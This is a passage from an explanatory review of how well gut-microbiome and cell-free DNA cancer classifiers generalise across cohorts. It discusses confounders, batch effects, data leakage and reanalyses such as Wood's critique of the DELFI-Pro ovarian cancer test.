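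Two results make that explanation less likely. According to Li and colleagues, the drugs mainly raise *Veillonella* and *Streptococcus*, which are not among the strongest markers of colorectal cancer. Piccinno's team applied a classifier trained on other studies to patients who all had advanced colorectal cancer. It distinguished those whose original tumour was still in the bowel from those whose tumour had been removed, with an AUC of 0.78. Drug use alone would not obviously produce that difference, although surgery can change gut bacteria in other ways.

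Age is another confounder that cross-cohort testing could miss. In the data Thomas and colleagues used, French patients averaged 66.8 years old and French controls 60.6. If ages are roughly normally distributed, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.65 in the French study and 0.64 in the Chinese one, but close to 0.50 in the Austrian and American studies. Age therefore cannot explain an average AUC of 0.84, and adjusting for age, sex and body mass index barely changed the links between individual species and cancer.

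A classifier might also detect illness in general instead of cancer. Wirbel and colleagues set the threshold of their leave-one-study-out models so that 10% of controls tested positive, then applied them to people with diabetes, Parkinson's disease or inflammatory bowel disease. Between 9% and 13% of these patients tested positive, so the models were fairly specific to cancer. Models trained on a single study produced more false positives.

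Some of these studies do have technical differences between cases and controls. *Melody* reports that the number of reads per sample differed significantly between cancer patients and controls in some of five colorectal cancer datasets. This difference would help a model in a new study only if the same imbalance recurred there.

More recent tests, including CRC-TrustBench, give similar figures, although Zhang and colleagues caution that holding out existing studies does not replace recruiting a new cohort. *Toward AI-Driven Detection of Asymptomatic Chronic Conditions from Stool Metagenomics* cites a 2025 classifier based on 16S data whose AUC fell from 0.90 internally to 0.82 in other populations. The original paper, *Gut microbiome-based machine learning model for early colorectal cancer and adenoma screening*, reports that the classifier produced few false positives in new cohorts but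 had trouble detecting early lesions. A 2026 review, *Gut microbiome biomarkers for colorectal cancer detection*, found an average AUC of 0.89, but most of the models were built on data from fewer than 200 people, and many were tested only within their own cohort.

An AUC of 0.85 is also modest for a screening test. If the scores of cases and controls are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that gives 10% of healthy people a false alarm would detect about 57% of cancers. Piccinno's team found little difference between the gut bacteria of healthy people and those with adenomas, so the test would miss most adenomas, which can be removed to prevent cancer.

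### Inflammatory bowel disease

Classifiers for inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, also transfer well. Ning, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Microbiome and metabolome features in inflammatory bowel disease*, trained random forests on 31 species, leaving out each of six cohorts in turn for testing. The AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. These scores may be optimistic because the team chose the species using all six cohorts, including the one left out. Three further cohorts that were not used to choose the species are a better test, and the AUCs there were 0.72, 0.91 and 0.96.

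Jin and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 for Crohn's disease in a held-out dataset, and 0.87 for colorectal cancer. They had first discarded datasets in which their classifiers could not distinguish patients from controls, which probably made the remaining training data cleaner than a typical collection.

In *Performance of IBD machine learning classifiers varies across microbiome training data*, Cirolia, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) compared training sets drawn from seven shotgun studies. Classifier performance depended on the training data used, but not on how geographically diverse those data were.

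### Alzheimer's disease

*Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer’s disease classifiers* (Chakravarthy, October 2026) reports one of the most thorough cross-cohort tests of gut microbiome classifiers for a disease outside the gut. Chakravarthy reprocessed raw 16S data from 401 people in three Chinese cohorts and one from Kazakhstan, then trained logistic regression and LightGBM models to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from cognitively normal controls. Chakravarthy chose each model's genera using only its training data.

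| Cohort | Logistic regression, within cohort | Logistic regression, cohort left out | LightGBM, within cohort | LightGBM, cohort left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 86 people | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.673 | 0.596 |
| China, 171 people | 0.890 | 0.679 | 0.842 | 0.653 |
| China, 60 people | 0.996 | 0.812 | 0.970 | 0.788 |
| Kazakhstan, 84 people | 0.737 | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.525 |
| Average | 0.822 | 0.652 | 0.774 | 0.641 |

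All eight AUCs fell when the model was trained on other cohorts. The 95% interval for the drop excluded zero for both models in the cohorts of 171 and 60 people, but not in the other two cohorts. Those two had lower within-cohort AUCs, which left less room for a drop, and their estimates were imprecise. A shortage of training data cannot explain the drops, because every model for a left-out cohort was trained on at least 230 people, while the within-cohort models were trained on at most 154.

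Cohort explained 17.2% of the variation in gut bacteria, and diagnosis explained 1.4%. The gap depends partly on the choice of cohorts, because the Kazakh laboratory used a different sequencing machine and read each DNA fragment from only one end. Among the three Chinese cohorts, which sequenced the same region of the 16S gene with the same kind of machine, cohort explained 5.9% and diagnosis 2.3%. A batch probe trained on these four cohorts and a South Korean one still identified each Chinese cohort with an AUC of at least 0.98.

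These shares are a poor guide to whether a classifier will transfer. Colorectal cancer also explained only 1.4% of the variation in Piccinno's data, though with a different distance measure, yet those classifiers worked in new cohorts. Wirbel and colleagues likewise found that gut bacteria as a whole varied more with the study a sample came from than with cancer, but 26 of the 29 species most strongly linked to cancer showed the opposite pattern. This is partly because those species were chosen for their link to cancer.

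### Why correction changed so little

Chakravarthy applied two correction programs, MMUPHin and ComBat-seq (a version of ComBat for sequencing counts). Run without the diagnoses, neither program changed the average AUC in left-out cohorts by more than 0.007. Results got worse when Chakravarthy supplied the diagnoses, including those of the test cohort. For logistic regression, ComBat-seq then lowered the average AUC from 0.640 to 0.493, and the AUC in the Kazakhstan cohort was 0.308.

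Correction without the diagnoses had so little effect partly because the proportion of patients was similar in every cohort, between 49% and 58%. A confounder-only baseline, which predicts diagnosis from the cohort alone, therefore has an AUC of about 0.55, so learning to recognise the cohorts could have improved the models' predictions only slightly.

Laboratory differences can still distort the measurements in the test cohort. But Chakravarthy's models used log abundances, so an extraction kit that recovers only half of one genus lowers that genus's log abundance by roughly the same amount in every sample that contains it. Correcting such a uniform shift barely changes the AUC of a logistic regression. Methods that learn a correction while training the classifier, such as DEBIAS-M and GDmicro, may help more, but Chakravarthy did not test them.

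Differences between cohorts in how patients compare with controls are probably more harmful. Eight genera, including *Bifidobacterium* and *Lactobacillus*, had positive weights in the logistic regression for at least one cohort and negative weights for another, with each sign consistent in at least eight of the ten cross-validation folds. *Romboutsia*, for example, predicted Alzheimer's disease in Kazakhstan but normal cognition in all three Chinese cohorts.

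These reversals are weaker evidence of real differences than they may seem, because any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their samples, so a chance pattern in one cohort can give a genus the same sign in almost every fold. *Akkermansia*, by contrast, had a positive weight in all four cohorts. Any two logistic regressions shared about five of their 20 most important genera, compared with two expected by chance. For LightGBM, the overlap was no greater than chance.

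### The cohort with an AUC of 0.996

The smallest Chinese cohort had 30 patients and 30 controls, and logistic regression separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. Chakravarthy repeated the cross-validation with 50 different divisions into folds, and the average AUC was the same. None of 1,000 runs with shuffled diagnoses came close to that value. These checks rule out a lucky split, but a consistent difference in how patient and control samples were processed in the laboratory could produce the same results as a real effect of disease.

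The sequencing records list an average read length of 600 bases for each of the 30 patients and 602 for each of the 30 controls. Chakravarthy had cut all the reads to the same length, so the models could not have used this difference directly. But because it matches diagnosis exactly, it suggests that the laboratory handled the two groups separately, and other effects of that handling could remain in the data. The public records do not identify the plates or sequencing runs, and no statistical adjustment can separate read length from diagnosis when the two match exactly.

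Models trained on the other three cohorts reached an AUC of 0.812 in this one, their best result in any cohort. They could not have learned effects specific to this laboratory, so the score looks like evidence of a real disease signal, though it is not conclusive. If processing changed the bacterial profiles of patients but not those of controls, it would move the two groups' scores apart or together in almost any model. It may, by chance, have raised patients' scores relative to controls' and so increased the AUC.

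### Weak signal, different populations or technical batch

A weak disease signal probably explains the low scores in the Kazakh cohort and the Chinese cohort of 86. In each, diagnosis explained only about 2% of the variation, which was not statistically significant, and even the within-cohort AUCs were modest. But a weak signal alone cannot explain why the AUC in the cohort of 171 was 0.890 with a model trained there and 0.679 with a model trained elsewhere, because it would make both AUCs low. The model trained on the cohort of 171 must have used something that distinguished patients from controls in that cohort but was less useful or absent in the others.

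The poor performance across cohorts may have a biological cause. Chakravarthy cites a review of 17 studies in which *Bacteroides* was more abundant in patients than in controls in North America but less abundant in China. National differences do not fully explain Chakravarthy's results, though. When Chakravarthy left out Kazakhstan and trained only on Chinese cohorts, the AUC for the Chinese cohort of 86 was still only 0.512 with logistic regression and 0.567 with LightGBM. Diets, medicines and diagnostic criteria could still differ within China, and the public data did not include diet.

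Technical differences between patients and controls are the most serious concern in the cohort of 60, but there is no comparable evidence against the cohort of 171. The most likely explanation seems to be a weak signal combined with local differences between patients and controls. How many of those differences arose in the laboratory cannot be determined from the data.

New measurements could distinguish between the explanations. If stored stool remains, one laboratory could reprocess samples from all four cohorts, with patients and controls mixed on every plate. Any improvement in cross-cohort accuracy would suggest that laboratory differences had been lowering it. If accuracy did not improve, researchers could recruit patients and controls at several hospitals under a single protocol and record their diets and medicines. Using patients' spouses as controls would reduce differences in diet,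 much as using siblings did in the autism study.

Researchers could use larger training sets to test whether the signal is weak but shared across cohorts. If so, accuracy in new cohorts should keep rising as they add patients, as it did for autism and Parkinson's disease. If accuracy levels off well below the within-cohort score even when every laboratory uses the same methods, the bacteria associated with Alzheimer's disease probably differ between populations.

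## Cell-free DNA cancer tests and where the blood was drawn

Studies of cell-free DNA blood tests for cancer often collect patients' blood at cancer hospitals and controls' blood elsewhere, a design problem that most of the gut cohorts avoided. The signal from an early tumour is also so small that a slight difference in how two sites handle their tubes can have a larger effect.

### How little of the DNA comes from an early tumour

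Enzymes cut up the DNA that dying cells release. Inside a cell, DNA wraps around spools of protein called nucleosomes, and the wrapped part resists cutting. The most common fragment in plasma is therefore about 166 base pairs long, with about 146 wrapped around one spool and the rest in a short linker. Fragments from tumours tend to be shorter. A test can use the lengths of the fragments, the sequences at their ends (end motifs) and the number that come from each part of the genome. Researchers call such measurements fragmentomics.

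The tumour fraction is the share of cell-free DNA that comes from the tumour. *Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing* (Wan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) puts it at 5–10% or more in late-stage cancer, but typically between 0.01% and 1%, or less, in early-stage cancer. The rest of the DNA comes from healthy cells, many of them blood cells.

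Plasma holds roughly 5 nanograms of cell-free DNA per millilitre, and one copy of the genome weighs about 3.3 picograms, so 4 millilitres contain about 6,000 copies. At a tumour fraction of 0.01%, on average fewer than one of those copies comes from the tumour, so a test for a single mutation will often find nothing. Many groups therefore look for patterns across the whole genome instead, but these are faint too. If a tumour has three copies of a chromosome arm instead of two, and the tumour fraction is 1%, the number of fragments from that arm rises by only 0.5%.

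### From the vein to the sequencer

White blood cells start to break down in the tube after the blood is drawn, and their DNA mixes with the cell-free DNA until a centrifuge separates the plasma. Risberg, Tsui and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Collection and Processing Procedures on Plasma Circulating Cell-Free DNA*, measured this in 231 blood samples from 62 cancer patients. In ordinary EDTA tubes at room temperature, the amount of cell-free DNA rose significantly after 48 hours. The fraction carrying the tumour's mutation fell significantly after 96 hours, although only five samples were stored that long. The number of mutant copies per millilitre hardly changed, so the tumour DNA was still there but diluted.

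Refrigeration slowed the increase, and tubes with a preservative that stabilises blood cells prevented it for a week. Three centrifugation protocols gave similar results, and shipping the preservative tubes had a negligible effect on copy-number profiles.

*The impact of preanalytical variables on the analysis of cell-free DNA* (Peng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the advice that followed. Blood in EDTA tubes is best processed within six hours, while blood in most preservative tubes can wait seven days or more. Plasma is preferable to serum, which contains more DNA from white cells. EDTA also blocks an enzyme that cuts DNA, so changing the anticoagulant could alter the fragments themselves as well as their number.

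Differences in laboratory processing also affect the measured fragment lengths. According to *Measurement Biases Distort Cell-Free DNA Fragmentation Profiles*, DNA extraction, library preparation (which readies the fragments for sequencing) and sequencing each recover some lengths better than others. The measured length profile is the true profile multiplied by the yield of each step at each length.

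Suppose that 20% of a healthy person's cell-free DNA fragments are short and 80% are long, so the ratio of short to long is 0.25. A kit that recovers short fragments only 90% as well as long ones lowers the ratio to 0.225, a change of 10%. If a tumour contributes 1% of the fragments and 40% of its fragments are short, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.253, a change of 1.3%, which is about one-eighth of the kit's effect.

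*A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction from cell-free DNA* (Wang, Mennea and colleagues, 2025) compared nine library kits using blood from ten healthy donors. After careful data processing, the fragment length profiles were similar across kits, but the end motifs still clustered by kit. One kit yielded more than four times the typical share of mitochondrial DNA, which other studies have found to be raised in cancer.

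Software affected measured fragment length even more than the kit did. With three of the kits, a common error in calculating length produced false peaks near 140 base pairs, close to the length at which tumour fragments are most enriched. Reprocessing all the raw data with one program removes this problem, but it can't undo changes to the sample in the tube. *GCfix* adds that the tube, the processing time and the kit also affect how well the sequencer captures regions rich in the bases G and C, which alters fragment counts across the genome.

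### Why patients and controls come from different places

A cancer hospital can collect blood from hundreds of newly diagnosed patients before surgery, but it sees few healthy people. A team that needs controls quickly may turn to a commercial biobank, a screening clinic or another group's published data. Tubes, delays and freezers differ between sources, so all of the differences above can correlate with the diagnosis.

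Wan's 546 colorectal cancer patients and 271 controls, who came from institutions and commercial biobanks in the United States, Germany and Scotland, also differed in age and sex. The patients' median age was 71 and the controls' was 60. About 52% of the patients were men, compared with 32% of the controls whose sex was known. A classifier using only sex would therefore have an AUC of about 0.60.

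### A colorectal cancer test scored five ways

Wan's team, from the company Freenome, sequenced each sample's DNA, counted the fragments that fell in each protein-coding gene and trained a support vector machine on the counts. About 80% of the cancers were stage I or II. The team then tested the method with five kinds of cross-validation, four of them designed to control for a particular confounder, and measured how well each confounder predicted cancer by itself.

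| Folds | Confounder controlled | AUC of that confounder alone, random folds | AUC of molecular model | Cancers detected at 85% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | 0.92 | 85% |
| By age band | Age | 0.71 | 0.91 | 79% |
| By processing batch | Batch | 0.72 | 0.91 | 85% |
| By processing date | Date | 0.69 | 0.90 | 73% |
| By batch, with institutions balanced | Institution | 0.87 | 0.83 | 71% |

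In cross-validation with random folds, a model given only the institution that supplied each blood sample detected 74% of the cancers at 85% specificity. The molecular model detected 85% of the cancers.

Holding out whole batches barely changed the molecular model's AUC, which suggests that the model did not rely much on differences between sequencing runs. It could still have relied on differences between institutions, because one institution's samples could be spread over many batches. To address this, the last scheme discarded samples until institution no longer predicted the diagnosis, and the AUC fell to 0.83.

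Wan and colleagues concluded that smaller training sets explained at least part of that fall in sensitivity. Discarding samples had cut the average training set from about 654 samples to 264, and sensitivity also fell when they shrank the training sets for random folds to similar sizes. They did not report how much of the loss was due to institution.

The model may score below even 0.83 at a new hospital. The last scheme assigned samples to folds by processing batch rather than institution, so the same institution could still supply both training and test samples. It also did not control for age. Each scheme dealt with only one main confounder, and Wan's team says that only an independent test set could show how well the model generalises.

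The team picked the support vector machine because it did best with random folds, where recognising the institution improves performance, and then used it in the other four schemes. This choice may also have favoured a classifier that relied on that shortcut. A method chosen with institutions balanced might have lost less performance.

Still, the balanced score is evidence of more than an institution effect, because institution alone had an AUC of 0.51 under that scheme, although the interval was very wide (0.28 to 0.74). The nature of the remaining signal is less clear. ichorCNA, a program that estimates tumour fraction from copy-number changes, predicted cancer with an AUC of only 0.67. The molecular model did better than that under every scheme, and better than chance even in samples with the lowest estimated tumour fractions.

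Wan and colleagues suggest that their classifier may detect changes in healthy cells, such as immune cells responding to the tumour. That is plausible, but a delay before centrifugation also changes the amount of DNA from white blood cells. A handling difference could therefore explain good performance at low tumour fractions about as well as an immune response could.

### The DELFI-Pro ovarian cancer test

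DELFI-Pro combines fragment and copy-number measurements with two blood proteins, CA-125 and HE4. In *Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer Using Cell-Free DNA Fragmentomes and Protein Biomarkers*, Medina, Velculescu and their colleagues tested it on 591 women. At a specificity above 99%, it detected 72% of stage I cancers, 69% of stage II, 87% of stage III and 100% of stage IV, compared with 34%, 62%, 63% and 100% for CA-125 alone.

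According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI 'Liquid Biopsies' Using Cell-Free DNA, Protein Biomarkers, Could Aid Early Detection* (2024), the discovery samples came from women treated at Dutch and Danish hospitals: 94 with ovarian cancer, 203 with benign growths and 182 with neither. The validation samples came from the United States. BioTechniques' *AI-based fragmentomic approach could turn the tide for ovarian cancer* lists 40 women with ovarian cancer, 50 with benign growths and 22 with neither in the validation group, and reports that the test detected 73% of those cancers.

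Wood's team suspected a confounder because DELFI-Pro was less accurate on the validation samples than on the discovery samples. The team then noticed that, in a figure in the original paper, several copy-number measurements were negative in most cancers and near zero in everyone else, yet had no relationship to the DELFI-Pro score among the cancers. The immediate cause was a plotting error that had reordered the row labels without moving the data. But the unusual block of samples was real, and it led the team to the 42 cancers from library batches 1 to 16, which contained no healthy samples.

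The copy-number measurements distinguished early batches from later ones better than they distinguished cancers from healthy samples. In the later batches, which held both cancers and healthy samples, none of the 39 measurements separated the two with an AUC above 0.75. But 17 exceeded that value when separating early-batch cancers from later-batch cancers, and three of those exceeded 0.9. The two proteins did not separate the batches.

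The table compares DELFI-Pro, with and without the 42 cancers, to models that use only the proteins. All of them distinguish cancer from healthy samples.

| Model | Cross-validated AUC | AUC on US samples | Cancers detected in cross-validation at >99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELFI-Pro, as published | 0.96 | 0.93 | 80% |
| DELFI-Pro without the 42 cancers | 0.94 | 0.95 | 67% |
| Two proteins, Wood's model | 0.96 | 0.99 | 70% |
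| Two proteins, original team's model | 0.96 | 0.98 | 72% |

After retraining, the weight on chromosome arm 18q, previously the model's second most important copy-number measurement, fell to zero, and arm 10p went from having no weight to being the most important. Some instability is normal when a training set loses 42 of its 94 cancers, but the changed weights and the lost sensitivity together suggest that the original weights partly reflected the early batches.

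The validation AUCs need more caution because they come from only 40 cancer patients and 22 healthy women, which gives 880 pairs to rank. DELFI-Pro misranked about 62 pairs as published and about 44 after retraining, while the two-protein model misranked about 9. Each healthy woman appears in 40 pairs, so one unusual control could account for the whole improvement from 0.93 to 0.95, and two could account for most of the gap to 0.99. The results give no sign that the DNA measurements help, but the sample is too small to show that they make the classification worse.

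The validation samples also shared some library batches with the discovery samples, which Wood's team calls a form of data leakage. The US samples tested the model on new patients and hospitals, but not entirely on new laboratory runs. The team found no strong batch effect in the validation data. Any leak should have favoured DELFI-Pro over the protein models, since library preparation doesn't affect protein measurements. Wood and colleagues recommend collecting and processing validation samples only after the training samples.

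Part of DELFI-Pro's published advantage over CA-125 came from the choice of threshold. The original team set each test's threshold above the highest score among healthy women in the discovery group, which for CA-125 meant 128.5 units per millilitre. Allowing one false positive among the 182 healthy women lowers the CA-125 threshold to 52.2. At that level, CA-125 alone detected 69% of the cancers in cross-validation, about as many as the retrained DELFI-Pro.

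Some of the DELFI-Pro authors suggested the experiment without the 42 cancers during the peer review of the reanalysis. PeerJ publishes the reviews and rebuttals of its articles, according to its *Review History*. Wood's team acknowledges that the copy-number changes seem to match those in TCGA's ovarian tumours and so may carry real information, but objects that nobody has shown that they add anything to two cheap protein tests.

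### Recruiting both groups at the same hospitals

A test for women who already have an ovarian mass avoids much of the recruitment problem, because women with cancer and women with benign masses attend the same clinics. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative discrimination of malignant and benign ovarian masses using cfDNA fragmentomics*, took blood from such women before surgery. They trained a model on 118 cancers and 118 benign masses from a hospital in Yunnan, then fixed the model and its threshold. The AUC was 0.930 in women who came to that hospital later and 0.932 in women at a hospital in Beijing.

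Here, adding the DNA measurements to the proteins did improve classification. A model with both had an AUC of 0.964 in Beijing, and removing the DNA score lowered it by 0.046. This doesn't contradict the DELFI-Pro reanalysis, which compared women with cancer to healthy women. Benign masses can also raise CA-125, so a protein-only model has more room to improve when it must tell them from cancer.

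Both hospitals followed the same written procedure, spun the blood within six hours and sent the plasma to one laboratory. The Beijing result therefore comes from a new hospital but doesn't test whether the score holds up when blood is handled differently. Liu and colleagues found no obvious separation between the hospitals on a PCA plot, but this is a weak test. They call for studies across independent laboratories. The women with cancer were also older (median age 56 versus 47). The DNA score still predicted cancer after adjustment for age and several other characteristics, but only 185 women had complete data for that analysis.

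### Harmonising fragment data

Harmonisation is meant to make existing data from different laboratories comparable. In their comparison of kits, Wang and colleagues applied ComBat-seq to end motifs from seven published studies. The healthy samples no longer clustered by study on a PCA plot, and differences between cancer and healthy samples remained. But the team did not train a classifier or test one on an unseen study, so they could not measure whether harmonisation helps diagnosis. They advise further evaluation before anyone adopts it.

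A year later, many of the same researchers presented a classifier called UNITE in *A scalable deep-learning framework for cancer detection using cell-free DNA* (Wang, Mennea and colleagues, 2026). They trained it on data from many studies covering 26 cancer types. They put 70% of each study's samples in the training set and held out the other 30%, so every held-out sample came from a study that was also in the training set. They also assembled a separate, unseen set of 373 samples.

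UNITE has two versions, a neural network and a set of decision trees. The team compared both versions with decision trees trained on the measurements used in DELFI, an earlier test, and with ichorCNA's estimate of the tumour fraction.

| Model | AUC, familiar studies | AUC, unseen set | Stage I–II, familiar studies | Stage I–II, unseen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITE, neural network | 0.945 | 0.758 | 0.936 | 0.660 |
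| UNITE, decision trees | 0.937 | 0.829 | 0.891 | 0.781 |
| DELFI measurements | 0.894 | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.591 |
| Tumour fraction alone | 0.688 | 0.742 | 0.613 | 0.670 |

The neural network performed best on studies represented in its training data, but its detection of early cancers fell the most in the unseen set, from 69% to 21% at 95% specificity. A team that tested only on the held-out set would have chosen the wrong version.

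The tumour fraction, in the last row, predicted cancer slightly better in the unseen set. It should have done worse if that set had contained cancers that shed less DNA, so harder cases are unlikely to explain the other three drops. The tumour-fraction model has a single input that reflects copy-number changes, which leaves it little opportunity to learn the quirks of a study. The neural network can learn many more, and the team found that it also needed the same sequencing depth in training and testing.

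The healthy controls in the unseen set came from one study and the cancer patients from several others, so differences in sample collection could have raised or lowered every AUC computed on it. The usual remedy, computing the AUC within each study, is impossible here because no study has both groups.

When Wang and colleagues removed batch effects before training the decision trees, performance on the unseen set fell. They had chosen to split within studies partly to avoid such overcorrection. Performance probably fell because some of the training studies enrolled only cancer patients, so removing differences between studies would also have removed some of the cancer signal. Differences in how samples were collected from controls and patients may also have raised the uncorrected model's score on the unseen set.

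More flexible corrections have the same problem. Optimal transport maps one laboratory's distribution of readings onto another's while changing the readings as little as possible. For a single measurement and equal numbers of samples, it matches the lowest reading in one laboratory to the lowest in the other, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. This can correct distortions that a shift and a change of scale would miss.

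Suppose, however, that half of the reference samples come from cancer patients but only a tenth of the new clinic's do, and that the measurement separates the two groups perfectly. The mapping then moves the top half of the clinic's samples into the cancer range. Healthy people's samples wrongly placed in that range make up 40% of the clinic's total. Fitting the mapping only on healthy samples, or on blood that both laboratories have measured, avoids this error. A fair test would then apply the fitted mapping to a study that was not used to train the classifier.

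### Comparing regions within one sample

Another approach is to build measurements that a kit can't easily distort. In *Knowledge-informed multimodal cfDNA analysis improves sensitivity and generalization in cancer detection*, De Falco, Grisolia and colleagues (2025) noticed that fragment lengths differed between studies even among healthy people. Their method, Fate-AI, compares regions of the genome that a given cancer often duplicates with regions it often deletes, within the same sample. Tumour DNA is over-represented in the first and under-represented in the second, so their fragment-length profiles should differ in a patient and match in a healthy person.

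Let a(L) and b(L) be the true shares of fragments of length L in the two sets of regions, and let r(L) be the kit's yield at that length. Leaving aside the rescaling of each profile to 100%, the measured difference is

r(L)a(L) − r(L)b(L) = r(L)(a(L) − b(L))

If the true profiles are the same, the difference is zero with any kit, so the kit can enlarge or shrink a real difference but not create one. This no longer holds if the yield also depends on the region, for instance because one set is richer in G and C.

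De Falco and colleagues tested the method on whole studies they had left out of training. Using fragment data alone, a model trained on their own patients had an AUC of 0.94 on a published melanoma study, compared with 0.83 for DELFI and 0.73 for ichorCNA. On a published colorectal cancer study, its AUC was 0.76, below ichorCNA's 0.81.

Adding methylation data gave an AUC of 0.90 for lung cancer in another outside study and perfect separation for breast and colorectal cancer, which had scored 0.89 and 0.88 in the team's own data. The researchers attribute these two higher scores mainly to the larger amount of tumour DNA in the outside patients' blood, so a rise in performance in a new study needs as much scrutiny as a drop.

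### What prospective trials can settle

In a prospective trial, researchers enrol people from the population that would use the test and draw their blood before anyone knows who has cancer. At each clinic, the same staff use the same tubes for people who turn out to have cancer and those who don't. This removes the main way a classifier can use collection site as a shortcut for detecting cancer. Clinics can still differ in their cancer rates, so the AUC within each clinic is still worth reporting.

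Such trials measure false-positive rates particularly well. In the DELFI-Pro data, one false positive among 182 healthy women gives a specificity of 99.5%, but the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. Wood's team assumes that 0.145% of women have ovarian cancer. If so, and if the test detects 70% of cancers, about 16% of positive results would be correct at a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 3% at 97%. A trial of 10,000 women would measure a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.14 percentage points. But it would include only about 15 cancers, so a sensitivity of 70% would be uncertain by more than 20 points either way.

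Lung cancer tests are further along. *Liquid Biopsy in Early Screening of Cancers* reports AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94 for DELFI in LUCAS, a prospective study. The validation study of a methylation test for more than 50 cancers instead compared people already known to have cancer with controls.

*Revolution of Circulating Tumor DNA* describes a later DELFI study of 958 people eligible for lung cancer screening. In the validation set, the test detected 84% of cancers with a specificity of 53%, so nearly half of people without cancer tested positive. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, those figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.78. Differences between this study's participants and those in LUCAS may explain much of the gap in performance. The same review describes a prospective study that aimed to enroll 15,000 people and had not yet reported results.

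Even a large trial covers only the procedures used in it. If every clinic uses the same type of tube and one laboratory does all the sequencing, the trial provides no evidence of how the test would perform at a second laboratory or with a new reagent kit. Measuring the same blood samples with the old and new procedures would check this more cheaply than another trial.

A trial can't establish that the classifier detects tumour DNA, because a model that relies on age, smoking or inflammation could also pass. These factors differ between people with and without cancer in the real population too. Such a model would be a valid predictor there, but it might add little to a questionnaire, so the trial should compare the classifier with a model based on age and other known risk factors.

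Finally, accurate detection does not necessarily save lives. Liu and colleagues cite a large British trial of ovarian cancer screening in which neither repeated CA-125 testing with follow-up tests nor yearly ultrasound significantly reduced deaths.
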